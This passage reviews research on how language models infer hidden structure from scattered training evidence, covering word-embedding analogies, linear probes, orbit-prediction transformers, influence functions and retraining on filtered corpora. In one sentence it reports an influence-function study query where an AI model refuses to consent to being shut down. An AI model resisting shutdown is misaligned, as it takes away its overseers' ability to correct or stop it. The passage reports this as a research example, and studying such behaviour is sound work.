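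It also changed a table of counts and left the text as it was. An earlier paper, *Understanding the Source of Semantic Regularities in Word Embeddings* (Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos, 2020), deleted sentences from the text and trained new embeddings, a method researchers have since applied to language models. The paper studied analogies such as "Paris is to France as Berlin is to Germany", which word embeddings can often complete by adding and subtracting vectors. For each type of relation, the researchers removed every sentence containing a related pair, such as Lisbon and Portugal, from a web corpus of about 2.4 billion words.

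In the harshest version, the researchers removed every sentence that contained any two words from the relation's vocabulary, including mismatched pairs such as Lisbon and France. They replaced each one with two new sentences, each containing one of the two words, so every word stayed about as common as before. Average accuracy on a standard set of analogies fell from 51.9% to 42.7%. Accuracy on world capitals fell from 49.4% to 33.6%, but accuracy on nationality adjectives, such as "Greece" and "Greek", fell only from 86.4% to 83.1%. The direct examples helped, but most of the ability did not depend on them.

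Korchinski, Karkada and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, explain these analogies with binary latent variables, such as male or female and royal or not royal. Each variable affects the co-occurrence counts of many words, so removing the counts for a few matching pairs leaves the analogies almost intact. When they deleted the matching pairs from Wikipedia's co-occurrence matrix, accuracy fell only minimally.

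### Why a few deletions make so little difference

Karkada and colleagues model the season as a hidden variable $t$ that makes words more or less likely. Each word $i$ has a time of year $t_i$ at which it is most common, and

$$P(i \mid t) = P(i)\left[1 + g(t - t_i)\right],$$

where $g$ is highest at zero, falls steadily towards the opposite side of the year and averages zero. They assume that, once the season is fixed, words occur independently of one another. Averaging over a year of length $T$ gives

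$$P(i,j) = P(i)P(j)\left[1 + K(t_i - t_j)\right], \qquad K(\Delta) = \frac{1}{T}\int g(u)\,g(u+\Delta)\,du.$$

The result depends only on the gap between the two words' peaks, not on the season itself. The model implies translation symmetry for every seasonal word, including the months.

For example, let $g(u) = 0.5\cos(2\pi u/T)$, so that a word is 50% more common than average at its peak and 50% less common half a year later. Then $K(\Delta) = 0.125\cos(2\pi\Delta/T)$. Two words with the same peak co-occur only 12.5% more often than chance, so any one pair gives only weak evidence.

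But the effects of the pairs add up, and with 1,000 such words spread evenly over the year, the eigenvalue of the yearly wave is about $0.125 \times 500 = 62.5$. Each month's position on the circle comes from a weighted sum of its entries with all 1,000 words. Deleting the entries for the twelve months removes twelve of the 1,000 terms, so the circle shrinks by about 1.2% and the months stay in order. If only 15 words varied with the season, the same deletion would remove most of the sum.

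The general argument uses two standard matrix theorems. Weyl's theorem limits how far a change to a matrix can move its eigenvalues, and the Davis–Kahan theorem limits how far the change can turn its eigenvectors. The second limit depends on the size of the change relative to the gaps between eigenvalues. Those gaps grow in proportion to the number of words that share the latent, while the deleted block stays 12 by 12.

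The circle depends on the embedding's limited size, which makes this an example of the compression argument simple enough to calculate. In the simplest version of the theory, vectors with as many numbers as there are words would reproduce every entry of the matrix, including the deleted ones, and the circle would vanish. An embedding with only 1,000 numbers per word keeps the strongest patterns, and the yearly pattern fills in the missing entries.

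The same calculation predicts where such inference should fail. A latent variable that affects few words has a small eigenvalue, so the embedding may not keep it. For example, the departure of one restaurant's chef changes a few words in forty reviews. The theory gives no reason to expect word co-occurrence to preserve this change, and a small deletion would damage it far more than it damages the pattern of the months. Co-occurrence also records only pairs of words, so the matrix would not capture a latent variable that appears only in longer combinations.

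### From word embeddings to language models

These experiments show that fitting word embeddings to the statistics of ordinary text can combine hints from millions of documents into an encoding of a latent variable. The evidence for language models is less direct, because none of the experiments retrained a language model after removing the links between months from its corpus.

Part of the evidence is a close resemblance between the predicted circle, curve and map patterns and those Karkada and colleagues found in the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. Earlier research also suggests that language models learn the correlations between pairs of words before more complicated ones. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) offers a possible mechanism. Attention, the operation that passes information between words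 in a transformer, has an average effect over a corpus that correlates strongly with co-occurrence. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, found that a model built from co-occurrence alone reproduces how another Gemma model arranges broad concepts and their subdivisions.

Language models' representations also depend on more than these co-occurrence statistics. When Gemma was given only the word "May", its representation of the word fell off the circle formed by the other months, but it moved onto the circle when the prompt said that May was a month. A static embedding can't make this adjustment because it has one vector for both the month and the verb.

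In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) measured how much of Gurnee and Tegmark's result can be explained by word statistics. He averaged the static vectors of the words in each name and fitted the same kind of probe to them. For the coordinates of places, the static vectors gave an $R^2$ of 0.50 to 0.59, depending on the embedding, compared with 0.88 to 0.91 for Llama-2. For the year of death, the static vectors gave 0.42 to 0.57. Most of the language models' advantage came from assigning places to the right country and people to the right century. Every method ordered items poorly within a country or century.

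Much of the remaining gap came from ambiguity about which place or person a name referred to. Barenholtz also used static vectors for individual Wikipedia articles, which separate places that share a name. These vectors matched the language models Pythia-2.8B on coordinates and Llama-2-7B on years of death.

Barenholtz concludes that a successful probe cannot distinguish a model of the world from fixed associations between words. This is a serious objection to calling the result a world model, but a much weaker objection to the idea that training pools hidden structure across documents, since the static vectors acquired their rough geography through such pooling. The coarse results also fit the theory, because places in one country share a language, institutions and much vocabulary, while far fewer words depend on whether a town is in the north or the south of it.

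A probe's score is also hard to interpret on its own. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing it with two reference points. The floor is the best $R^2$ achievable from some simple part of the input, and the ceiling is the best achievable from the whole input. The useful quantity is the share of the gap that the probe covers:

$$U = \frac{R^2_{\text{probe}} - R^2_{\text{floor}}}{R^2_{\text{ceiling}} - R^2_{\text{floor}}}.$$

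Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of simulated studies, which required estimating how much the studies' true effects varied. When the test data changed, a probe's score for a related quantity fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The ceiling on that score also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, because the new data contained less information. The probe covered 78% of the gap to the ceiling before the change and 82% after it, so its lower score doesn't show that the model's representation deteriorated.

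Garg also compared four well-known studies against a floor based on the input text. The studies had reported that models represent geography, Othello board states, truth and user demographics. Some of these claims held up, but the input text largely explained others, so the same raw score can be good evidence in one case and weak evidence in another.

Even a probe that beats the baseline shows only that the model encodes the variable. Finding the months arranged in a circle does not show that a model uses the circle to answer "What is five months after November?", although some researchers have found evidence that models do calculate with such circles. A correct answer also does not show that the model can state what it inferred from words like "ski", because it could have learned the order of the months from the many texts that list them.

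### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

A latent can also affect an entire corpus without becoming the basis of a model's predictions. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 20 billion tokens from 10 million simulated solar systems. Each training sequence listed the planets' positions at regular intervals. The orbits all followed Newton's law of gravitation, but no sequence stated the law or gave the forces. The model predicted positions in new solar systems with an $R^2$ above 0.9999.

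To test whether the model had learned the law, the researchers used an "inductive bias probe", which, unlike a linear probe, retrains the model. They fine-tuned the model on many small, artificial datasets in which the right output depended only on the planets' true masses, relative positions and relative velocities. A model that organised orbits by these quantities should then give similar outputs for orbits with similar values. Instead, the model often gave similar outputs for very different states and different outputs for very similar ones.

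They also fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet, then searched for the formula that best described its predictions. The true force is proportional to $m_1m_2/r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses and $r$ is the distance between them. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none resembled the true one. One was $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which does not depend on distance. The same search recovered the correct law from a comparison model that received the true state as its input.

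In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) reply that the fine-tuning destroyed what it was meant to measure. They repeated the orbit experiment and fitted a linear probe to the pretrained model without changing the model's weights. The probe's estimates of the force had a correlation of 0.91 with the true values in unfamiliar solar systems. After full fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.05. The fine-tuning data all had the same star mass, which may have caused the model to lose information needed elsewhere.

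Fine-tuning can also overstate what a model had already learned. Internò and colleagues tested models that made poor predictions about exploding stars, and a linear probe recovered almost none of the physics from them. Full fine-tuning still reached a correlation of 0.71, presumably because the fine-tuning itself taught the models the physics.

Their result is good evidence that the orbit model encodes force, but weaker evidence that it encodes the law. Force determines acceleration, which can be approximated by a linear combination of three successive positions, $(x_{t+1} - 2x_t + x_{t-1})/\Delta t^2$, where $\Delta t$ is the time step. A model that holds the last two positions and an accurate prediction of the next one therefore has much of what a linear probe needs to recover force, however it made the prediction. A model can encode force in this sense and still fail to use it when it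 extrapolates to a new task, so the two studies don't necessarily conflict.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked instead at how the original model was trained. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a separate token, so the model began with no information about which bins were neighbours. After training, a linear probe recovered the bins' positions with an $R^2$ of only 0.86, which is too rough for calculating distances well.

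Liu and colleagues then trained transformers on continuous coordinates, adding some noise to make the models more stable. With the previous 100 positions as input, probes recovered the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse with an $R^2$ of about 0.998 and the force with an $R^2$ of about 0.9. With only two positions, the force score rose to about 0.999 and the ellipse scores fell to about 0.9. The first model resembles Kepler's description of orbits as ellipses, and the second resembles Newton's description in terms of force. The Keplerian model predicted more accurately because fitting a curve to many points is less sensitive to noise.

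Training data can also fit more than one physical law equally well. *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (Yuan and Liu, 2026) compares gravity, which weakens with the square of the distance, with a spring-like force that strengthens in proportion to it. With suitable units, an object moving in a circle of radius 1 follows exactly the same path under both, so even a perfect recording of unlimited length would not show which force was acting. If the object starts at rest at radius 2, however, its initial acceleration is 1/4 under gravity and 2 under the spring-like force.

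The orbits in the experiment by Vafa and colleagues were more varied than a single circle, so this exact ambiguity doesn't explain their result. The comparison between Kepler and Newton suggests instead that a model may not learn a latent variable, even one that affects a whole corpus, when something else in the prompt predicts the next token as well or better. Gravitation affected every position in the corpus, far more than the season affects Wikipedia, yet a model that could see a long stretch of orbit predicted better by fitting an ellipse.

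## Tracing a model's answers back to its training documents

If a model's answer is that a restaurant's chef has quit, neither the answer nor a probe can show whether the model inferred this from forty reviews or learned it from one local newspaper. Researchers therefore also estimate how much each training document contributed to an answer.

The most direct way to test whether an answer depends on a document would be to remove the document, retrain the model from scratch and see whether the answer changes. Doing this for every document would take billions of training runs. An influence function is a formula that estimates the result from the finished model, without retraining.

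### The formula

Suppose training has found the weights $\theta^*$ that minimise the average loss over $N$ documents $z_1, \dots, z_N$. Now give one document $z$ a small extra weight $\varepsilon$, so that training minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(z_i,\theta) + \varepsilon L(z,\theta).$$

At the new minimum, the gradient of this expression is zero. Differentiating that condition with respect to $\varepsilon$, at $\varepsilon = 0$, gives

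$$H\,\frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} + \nabla L(z,\theta^*) = 0,$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. This determines how the weights would move. Let $f$ be the quantity of interest, such as the log-probability of the model's answer. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{df}{d\varepsilon} = -\nabla f(\theta^*)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z,\theta^*).$$

The last factor gives the direction in which the document pushes the weights, and the first gives which weight changes would affect the answer. The inverse Hessian accounts for the rest of the corpus. One document can move the weights far only in directions that the other documents constrain weakly. Setting $\varepsilon = 1/N$ estimates the effect of adding a second copy of the document, and $\varepsilon = -1/N$ the effect of removing it.

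### Three documents about a café

Suppose a corpus has three documents about a café. According to the first, soup and bread together cost 12 euros; the second, soup costs 2 euros more than bread; and the third, soup costs 4 euros. No document gives the price of bread. A toy model has two weights, its estimates $s$ and $b$ of the two prices, and its loss on each document is half the squared error.

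The documents are slightly inconsistent, and the values that fit them best are $s = 6$ and $b = 5$. The Hessian there is diagonal, with entries 1 for $s$ and 2/3 for $b$, so its inverse multiplies the $b$ component of any gradient by 1.5.

| Document | Gradient for $(s, b)$ | Influence on $b$ | Predicted $b$ without it | Actual $b$ without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s + b = 12$ | $(-1, -1)$ | 1.5 | 4.5 | 2 |
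| $s - b = 2$ | $(-1, 1)$ | −1.5 | 5.5 | 8 |
| $s = 4$ | $(2, 0)$ | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The formula correctly identifies the two documents that determine the price of bread and whether each one raises or lowers it. It gets the size of the effect badly wrong because it extrapolates linearly and each document is a third of the corpus. The error shrinks when each document is a tiny share of the corpus.

Without the third document, the model fits the other two perfectly with $s = 7$ and $b = 5$, so both gradients are zero and both documents have zero influence. Yet the model needs both documents to determine the price of bread.

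Language models have a milder form of this problem. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* that the gradient of the usual loss, $-\log p$, contains a factor of $1-p$. The gradient is therefore almost zero for a token that the model predicts confidently, even if that token expresses the fact.

### From two weights to billions

The Hessian of a model with 7 billion weights has about $5 \times 10^{19}$ entries, so it is far too large to store, let alone invert. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used an approximation called EK-FAC to make the calculation feasible for models with up to 52 billion weights.

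EK-FAC treats each layer of the network separately. Within a layer, it replaces the large matrix with a product of two small ones, which record how the layer's inputs vary together and how the gradients at its outputs vary together. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this reduces the number of entries from 280 trillion to about 34 million. EK-FAC then corrects the strength of the curvature along each of the product's main directions.

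The formula also assumes that training has reached a unique minimum, which large networks don't do. Grosse and colleagues therefore interpret the score as an estimate of what would happen if someone adjusted the finished model to fit one document better, with a penalty for changing its other outputs or moving its weights far. This is narrower than estimating how the model would have turned out if it had never trained on the document. They expect the method to miss events such as the formation of a complex circuit or a reorganisation of the model's representations. Building a new concept from scattered hints, rather than selecting one the model already has, would probably involve such an event.

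Grosse and colleagues scaled each passage's score so that a value of 1 means one more copy of the passage would multiply the probability of the whole answer by $e$, or about 2.7. They searched at least 10 million passages for most of their queries. Scores above 0.1 were rare, and none of the eight queries they plotted had a passage above 1, so the answers seemed to depend on many passages.

Larger models drew on training passages that matched the query less literally. In one query, an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million weights, the top passages shared little with the query beyond words such as "continue" and "existing". For the 52-billion-weight model, they included a science-fiction scene with a spaceship's lonely computer and a story about a man close to death in a desert.

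### Facts and procedures in Command R

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used the same method to compare how models answer factual questions with how they solve simple mathematical problems. They studied two Command R models from the AI company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion weights. Ranking the whole corpus for a single question would have taken about as much computation as pretraining, so they sampled 5 million 512-token passages from across the pretraining run.

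Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical ones. The smaller model did two-step arithmetic, such as $(7-4) \times 7$, and the larger one solved linear equations. Both also calculated the slope of a line through two points. The models wrote out their steps, and the researchers measured each passage's influence on the entire answer. They divided this influence by the answer's information content in nats to make long and short answers comparable.

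If a model has learned a general procedure, the same passages should matter for every problem that requires it, which wouldn't be the case if the model looked up each answer separately. For each pair of questions, Ruis and colleagues calculated the correlation between the two sets of 5 million scores. Scores for problems of the same type were clearly correlated in three of the four combinations of model and task, most strongly for slope problems in the larger model. There was no correlation for most pairs of factual questions or for most pairs of control questions, which resembled the mathematical ones but required no reasoning. Some of the correlation seemed to come from the way the models formatted their steps.

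They then looked for the answers among the 500 most influential passages for each question. They found the answer for 55% of the smaller model's factual questions and 30% of the larger model's, which were more obscure (such as when the Beinecke Library opened). Some of the passages were in Spanish or Portuguese. For the mathematical problems, they found the answer only twice with the smaller model, both times split between separate passages, and never with the larger one. A lack of answers in the sample doesn't fully explain this, because for 13 of the 20 arithmetic problems, lower-ranked passages contained the results of intermediate steps.

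Passages showing the method did rank highly. Formulas or code for calculating a slope appeared among the top 100 passages for 16 of the smaller model's 20 slope problems and all 20 of the larger model's. One passage was a JavaScript function that divided the difference in $y$ by the difference in $x$.

Individual passages also had less influence per nat on mathematical answers than on factual ones, and the amount varied less from question to question. In the larger model, however, influence was more concentrated in the top passages for mathematics than for facts, although Ruis and colleagues think this may be noise. They suggest that a model may need to see a fact many times to memorise it.

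Another possible explanation is that the models relied on rare passages that the sample missed, in which case every passage in the sample would have little influence. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely because the top passages were clearly relevant and it would be odd for a model to rely on rare sources for simple subtraction and multiplication.

Learning a method from many worked examples and explicit formulas is useful generalisation, but it differs from working out a fact that no document states. The slope formula is not a hidden variable, since at least 20 passages in the sample set it out in code or mathematics. The models also wrote out their intermediate results, so they combined the steps in the context window. The results still resemble the pooling of evidence across documents, because thousands of passages apply the same procedure to different numbers, and the compression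 argument implies that a model should learn that procedure once.

### Training with and without the evidence

Influence scores are only estimates, and Ruis and colleagues could not retrain Command R to check them. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) used models small enough to train twice. They chose a grammatical pattern or a set of facts, trained one model on the full corpus and another on the corpus without the relevant sentences, and tested which answers the second model got wrong. They then checked whether influence functions could find the removed sentences.

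The models had the architecture of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and were trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens of Common Corpus, a collection of openly licensed text. One more pair was trained on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia.

For some grammatical patterns, the filter clearly removed what the model had been learning from. Filtering out sentences with words like "himself" lowered the model's accuracy at choosing the right reflexive pronoun from 75.0% to 49.9%, about the rate of random guessing. Accuracy on sentences such as "There are few cars" fell only from 98.1% to 91.3%, probably because the filter missed some examples.

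Influence functions found these sentences with mixed success. The researchers took questions that only the full model had answered correctly and ranked sentences by their estimated effect on the model's preference for the correct version over the incorrect one. With K-FAC, a simpler relative of EK-FAC, 86% of the top ten sentences were of the right kind for questions like "There are few cars", but only 30% were for questions about reflexive pronouns. Many of the other sentences ranked for reflexive pronouns were still relevant, such as "The boy hurt his knee" for a question about "The boy hurt himself". A standard keyword search found sentences with reflexive pronouns every time.

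The researchers used a multiple-choice benchmark of facts such as a country's capital or a person's birthplace, with about 32 options per question on average. A model had to rank the right answer first in three different phrasings to get credit. They considered only facts whose two names, such as Warsaw and Poland, appeared together in at least ten sentences of the corpus.

They then deleted the evidence for every such fact that the full model had learned. This meant deleting all sentences containing both names, and those containing only one if that name had fewer than 30,000 mentions. It removed 0.6% of the sentences in Common Corpus and 1.2% of those in Wikipedia.

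| | Common Corpus | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Facts with enough support in the corpus | 601 | 3,221 |
| Correct with the full corpus | 113 (18.8%) | 659 (20.5%) |
| Correct after filtering | 91 (15.1%) | 556 (17.3%) |
| Correct only with the full corpus | 52 | 261 |
| Correct both times | 61 | 398 |
| Correct only after filtering | 30 | 158 |

Accuracy fell by only 3.7 and 3.2 percentage points, but this understates the effect of the filtering. The filtered models lost 46% of the facts that the full model knew from Common Corpus and 40% of those it knew from Wikipedia. Gains on other facts partly offset these losses.

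### Why many facts survived the filter

The other 61 and 398 facts are the interesting ones. If a model can still name a country's capital after researchers remove every sentence that mentions both, it might have inferred the answer from indirect evidence. For example, text about the country's government may describe the same streets and buildings as text about the city. Such evidence may be weak, as when a Polish surname makes someone more likely to have been born in Warsaw than in Lima.

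The test's format is another possible explanation. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that removing sentences about Warsaw eliminates it as a wrong answer to other questions, so a model can then choose Prague for the Czech Republic. They propose this for the 30 and 158 facts that the models got right only after filtering. Indirect evidence explains those gains poorly, because the filter had not targeted the sentences that supported them. Elimination could also explain why the models still got some other facts right after filtering.

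The result also depends on how the researchers scored answers. They compared the total probability of each completed sentence, which favours short names. When they adjusted for length, accuracy on the Common Corpus facts rose from 7.4% with the full corpus to 8.9% after filtering. Because the effect changes direction with the scoring rule, it is weak evidence about what the models know. The researchers also trained only one model of each kind and shuffled the data separately for each, so some answers would probably have changed even without filtering.

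Finally, the filter may have missed direct evidence. It searched for each name, known aliases and adjectives such as "Polish", but it could miss a nickname, an unusual spelling or a name garbled in scanning. The researchers acknowledge that their matching may be incomplete.

Elimination and missed evidence are both ordinary problems, and the study gives specific reasons to expect them. They could explain the results without inference, though the results don't rule inference out. Sorting the surviving facts could help separate the explanations. Elimination should be more common for questions with few plausible options, missed evidence for names with many variants, and inference for facts that many related sentences hint at.

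Influence functions didn't settle the matter. For facts that only the full model knew, at most 35% of the top ten sentences for Common Corpus, and 26% for Wikipedia, contained both names. In the Wikipedia model, 66% of K-FAC's top ten sentences contained only one of the names.

Those sentences may have scored highly without being indirect evidence for an inference. A sentence that mentions only Paris may simply make "Paris" a more likely answer to any question about a capital. Sentences with one name are also much more common than sentences with both. And the researchers had rescaled the scores in a way that boosts very short texts, so fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." ranked highly.

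### Evidence spread over many documents

An inference from forty reviews is close to the hardest case for this method. If thirty-nine reviews would have been enough, even a perfect leave-one-out score would be close to zero for every review, because removing any one of them changes almost nothing. Similarly, if two newspapers report the chef's departure, removing either report loses nothing, though removing both would erase the fact. Adding up the scores doesn't solve this, because the sum leaves out how the documents interact.

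Yu and colleagues measured how much repetition affects tracing by fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, such as a function that always returns the same value. They knew which documents supported each fact, so they counted how many of those documents each method ranked at the top. EK-FAC found 70% of the supporting documents when each fact had one, but 45% when each had 50. When the model had to learn a rule for sorting objects by their properties, no gradient-based method found more than 32%.

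Much of this failure came from averaging over whole documents, which hid the effect of the few tokens that mattered. Yu and colleagues replaced the loss with $-\log\left[p/(1-p)\right]$, which removes the troublesome factor of $1-p$, and counted only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens. EK-FAC then found nearly all the documents for the simple facts. On a separate benchmark, they removed the top-ranked documents and retrained the model. Accuracy fell by 46% when the ranking used both changes, compared with 30% for the standard method. But each document in their own test supported its fact directly, and they leave to future work answers whose support is spread over several documents.

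Small scores are also hard to distinguish from chance. *f-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) points out that the same example can look critical in one training run and irrelevant in the next. To account for this randomness, *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) studies how a document changes the whole range of models that training might produce. It shows that influence functions follow naturally from this approach, without assuming a single minimum. This gives influence functions a better theoretical basis, but a researcher with one finished model still has only one sample from that range.

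Attribution is more useful for casting doubt on whether a model inferred something than for establishing that it did. If a highly ranked page reports that the chef has quit, the model could have learned this directly. If no such page turns up, one may still exist outside the sample, in another language or with a misleadingly low score. Many reviews with small positive scores would be consistent with inference, but equally consistent with the model having learned only which words reviewers use about this restaurant.

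Testing the reviews' combined effect requires retraining the model without any of them. Influence scores can help choose what to remove. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses them to select sentences for deletion.

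## Removing the direct evidence and training again

With a small enough model, researchers can delete text, retrain and compare the new model with the original, instead of estimating the text's effect from influence scores. If they remove every sentence that states a fact or contains a construction, and the new model still gets it right, the model must have learned it from something else in the corpus.

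In a seminar talk about 48 models trained on between a million and a billion words, Warstadt (2023) described two things this comparison can show. If the new model does worse than the original, the direct evidence had an effect. If it still does better than chance, indirect evidence was enough to teach at least part of the rule.

The second conclusion holds only if the researchers exclude several other explanations. The filter may have missed some direct evidence. Deleting text also shrinks the corpus, so the comparison model should lose a similar amount of unrelated text. Two training runs on identical data give different models, so each condition needs several runs, preferably with matching initial weights and data order. A model might also pass the test without inferring the rule, by relying on which words often appear next to each other. Testing a simple word-counting model can reveal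 this.

### Grammar without examples

Much of this research uses BLiMP, a benchmark of English sentence pairs in which one sentence is grammatical and the other is not, such as "Craig explored that grocery store" and "Craig explored that grocery stores". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. The benchmark tests whether a model follows grammatical rules, not whether it can state them.

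Patil, Jumelet and colleagues (2024), in *Filtered Corpus Training (FiCT) Shows that Language Models can Generalize*, wrote 15 filters, each removing the direct evidence for one grammatical phenomenon from a corpus of Wikipedia sentences. They cut the original corpus and each filtered one to 2.4 million sentences. They then trained five transformers and five LSTMs (an older type of network) on each corpus, 160 models in all.

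Filtering reduced accuracy surprisingly little. Jumelet's thesis, *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024), reports average drops on the filtered phenomena of 4.6 percentage points for transformers and 5.4 for LSTMs. The drops were larger when a prepositional phrase separated the verb from its subject, as in "A sketch of lights doesn't appear", at 7.9 points for transformers and 23.2 for LSTMs.

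These averages make the inference look somewhat easier than it was. Some filters removed a construction only when it contained words from the benchmark, so the model could still see the same construction with other words. Filtering also generally narrowed the gap between the probabilities of the two sentences, but a model that started with a wide gap still chose correctly, so its accuracy didn't fall. And filtering couldn't remove rules that models hadn't learned even from the full corpus. When Dai and colleagues rescored the published transformers trained on that corpus, the models scored 53%, 47% and 33% on three of the 15 phenomena, where guessing would score 50%.

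Another experiment in Jumelet's thesis studies something closer to a latent variable. Words like "any" and "ever" fit in "Nobody ate any cookies" but not in "Mary ate any cookies". They tend to appear in contexts that linguists call downward monotone, where a claim about a general kind implies the same claim about a particular kind. If nobody ate cookies, then nobody ate chocolate cookies, but Mary may have eaten cookies without eating chocolate ones. Ordinary sentences don't come with labels for this property, yet it affects word choice after negations, after "rarely", in questions and in many other places.

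A probe could tell the two kinds of context apart in LSTMs with 97% accuracy. Jumelet and his co-authors then removed every sentence containing a word like "any" from the training data and trained new models, which still encoded the distinction. To test whether models use the distinction to predict words, the researchers removed these words from one specific context at a time, such as after adverbs like "rarely". The models extended the pattern to the context where they had never seen it. They had evidently learned something general from the other contexts, and their word predictions depended on it.

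### A beautiful five days

English speakers usually say "five beautiful days", but they also accept "a beautiful five days", which puts a singular article before a plural noun. In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) found 2,448 examples of this construction in a 100-million-word corpus, or about 0.02% of its utterances. To pass their test, a model had to score a correct phrase above each of four corrupted versions, such as "a five beautiful days" and "beautiful five days".

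Transformers trained on the full corpus passed 70% of the time, and new ones trained without any of the 2,448 examples still passed 47% of the time. Misra and Mahowald put chance at 6.25% by treating the four comparisons as independent coin tosses. But all four involve the same correct phrase, so a model that ranked the five versions at random would pass 20% of the time. The 47% result is well above both figures, and models that only counted runs of two or four words scored zero.

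Another experiment tested whether a model would learn any odd word order this well. It replaced the examples in the training data with nonsense versions like "five beautiful a days". Models trained on this data passed only 37% of the tests on the nonsense order, although they had seen it in training. Models that had never seen the real construction scored higher on tests of that construction.

The filter might have missed some examples. It caught 17 of 18 in a hand-checked sample, but the researchers deliberately made the pessimistic assumption that it had missed 300. To test how much a model could learn from so few, they planted 300 nonsense examples among the real ones. The results barely changed.

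Misra and Mahowald could therefore test which other sentences the models had learned the construction from. They removed candidates along with the construction itself and measured the probability the models assigned to new examples of it. Removing phrases such as "a few days" and sentences such as "Five miles is a long way to go", which treat a plural quantity as a single thing, made new examples 36.5% less likely on average. Removing phrases like "the beautiful five days" had almost no effect, even though they look more like the construction.

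Another important but simpler source of evidence was that adjectives follow "a" about 15 times as often as numerals do, which favours "a beautiful five days" over "a five beautiful days". Evening out the two frequencies hurt both the language models and the word-counting model. Part of what looks like grammatical inference was therefore a preference about adjacent words, though the effect of phrases like "a few days" was largely absent from the word-counting model. Removing the same amount of random text did much less harm than removing either of these sources.

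### Finding the indirect evidence

Misra and Mahowald could test only the sources they had thought of. Dai and colleagues instead used influence functions to choose the sentences. They took the 15 phenomena and the Wikipedia sentences from Patil and colleagues' study and trained five transformers with 67 million weights each. For each phenomenon, they used a few hundred sentence pairs to rank the training corpus by influence, removed the sentences the filter marked as direct evidence, and kept the top 60,000, about 2.5% of the corpus.

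The researchers deleted these sentences and retrained the model with the same initial weights and data order. They trained another model after deleting 60,000 random sentences matched for length and word frequency. All the direct evidence stayed in both corpora. They then tested the models on sentence pairs they had not used for the ranking.

Removing the indirect evidence hurt performance more than removing the matched sentences for every phenomenon and every model. Averaged over the five models, the extra drop ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points across phenomena, with a median of about 12.

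| Test (right / wrong) | Full corpus | Without matched random sentences | Without indirect evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| This goose *isn't* / *weren't* bothering Edward | 92.6% | 93.1% | 89.9% |
| Craig explored that grocery *store* / *stores* | 94.1% | 94.2% | 85.6% |
| Boys that aren't disturbing Natalie *suffer* / *suffers* | 73.6% | 76.5% | 64.2% |
| *Only* / *Even* Bill would ever complain | 81.9% | 83.9% | 42.0% |
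| It's herself who Karen *criticized* / *criticized Karen* | 55.4% | 50.7% | 6.3% |

(Each row shows one example from a larger set of pairs.)

Patil and colleagues had shown that models can often manage without direct evidence. These results show that models also rely on indirect evidence when direct evidence is available. The deletions mainly affected the phenomenon they targeted, lowering accuracy on it by a median of 11.4 points and on other phenomena by only 0.3.

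The influential sentences tended to share structure with the phenomenon. For example, one phenomenon concerns words like "themselves" when the subject contains a relative clause, as in "A lot of patients who can sell some couch didn't investigate themselves". An influential sentence for it was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", where the subject contains a prepositional phrase instead. Dai and colleagues scored each sentence by the share of the filter's structural conditions that it met. In the 11 phenomena where this score could vary, indirect evidence scored between 1.3 and 62 times as high as matched random sentences, with a median of 4.7. Shared vocabulary mattered much less, and deleting the 60,000 sentences with the most similar wording usually had little effect.

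Related phenomena also drew on some of the same sentences, so one sentence can evidently help to teach several related rules. Two phenomena in the same grammatical category had 11.7% of their indirect evidence in common on average, compared with 5.8% for phenomena in different categories. Five of the benchmark's categories contained more than one of the phenomena, and grouping the phenomena by this overlap, without any information about grammar, recovered three of those five.

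Some of the sentences counted as indirect evidence contain direct examples of the rule. One influential sentence for agreement between "those" and a plural noun contained "those products", which passed the filter because "products" was not on the benchmark's word list. Dai and colleagues did not check a sample by hand to see how often the filters missed direct examples. Their test pairs also came from the same templates as the pairs used for the ranking, so the deleted sentences may have helped the model learn quirks of those templates as well as the grammar.

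A model that has simply lost a rule should fall to about 50%, but the largest losses went far below that. The retrained models fell to 6% on the "herself" pairs in the last row, and to 4% on questions such as "Should I ever join?", where even the original models scored only 31%. Because the retrained models preferred the wrong sentence almost every time, the deleted sentences had probably been counteracting some other preference rather than teaching a secure rule. In general, the worse the original models did on a phenomenon, the more accuracy the retrained models lost.

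### Where the models fail to generalise

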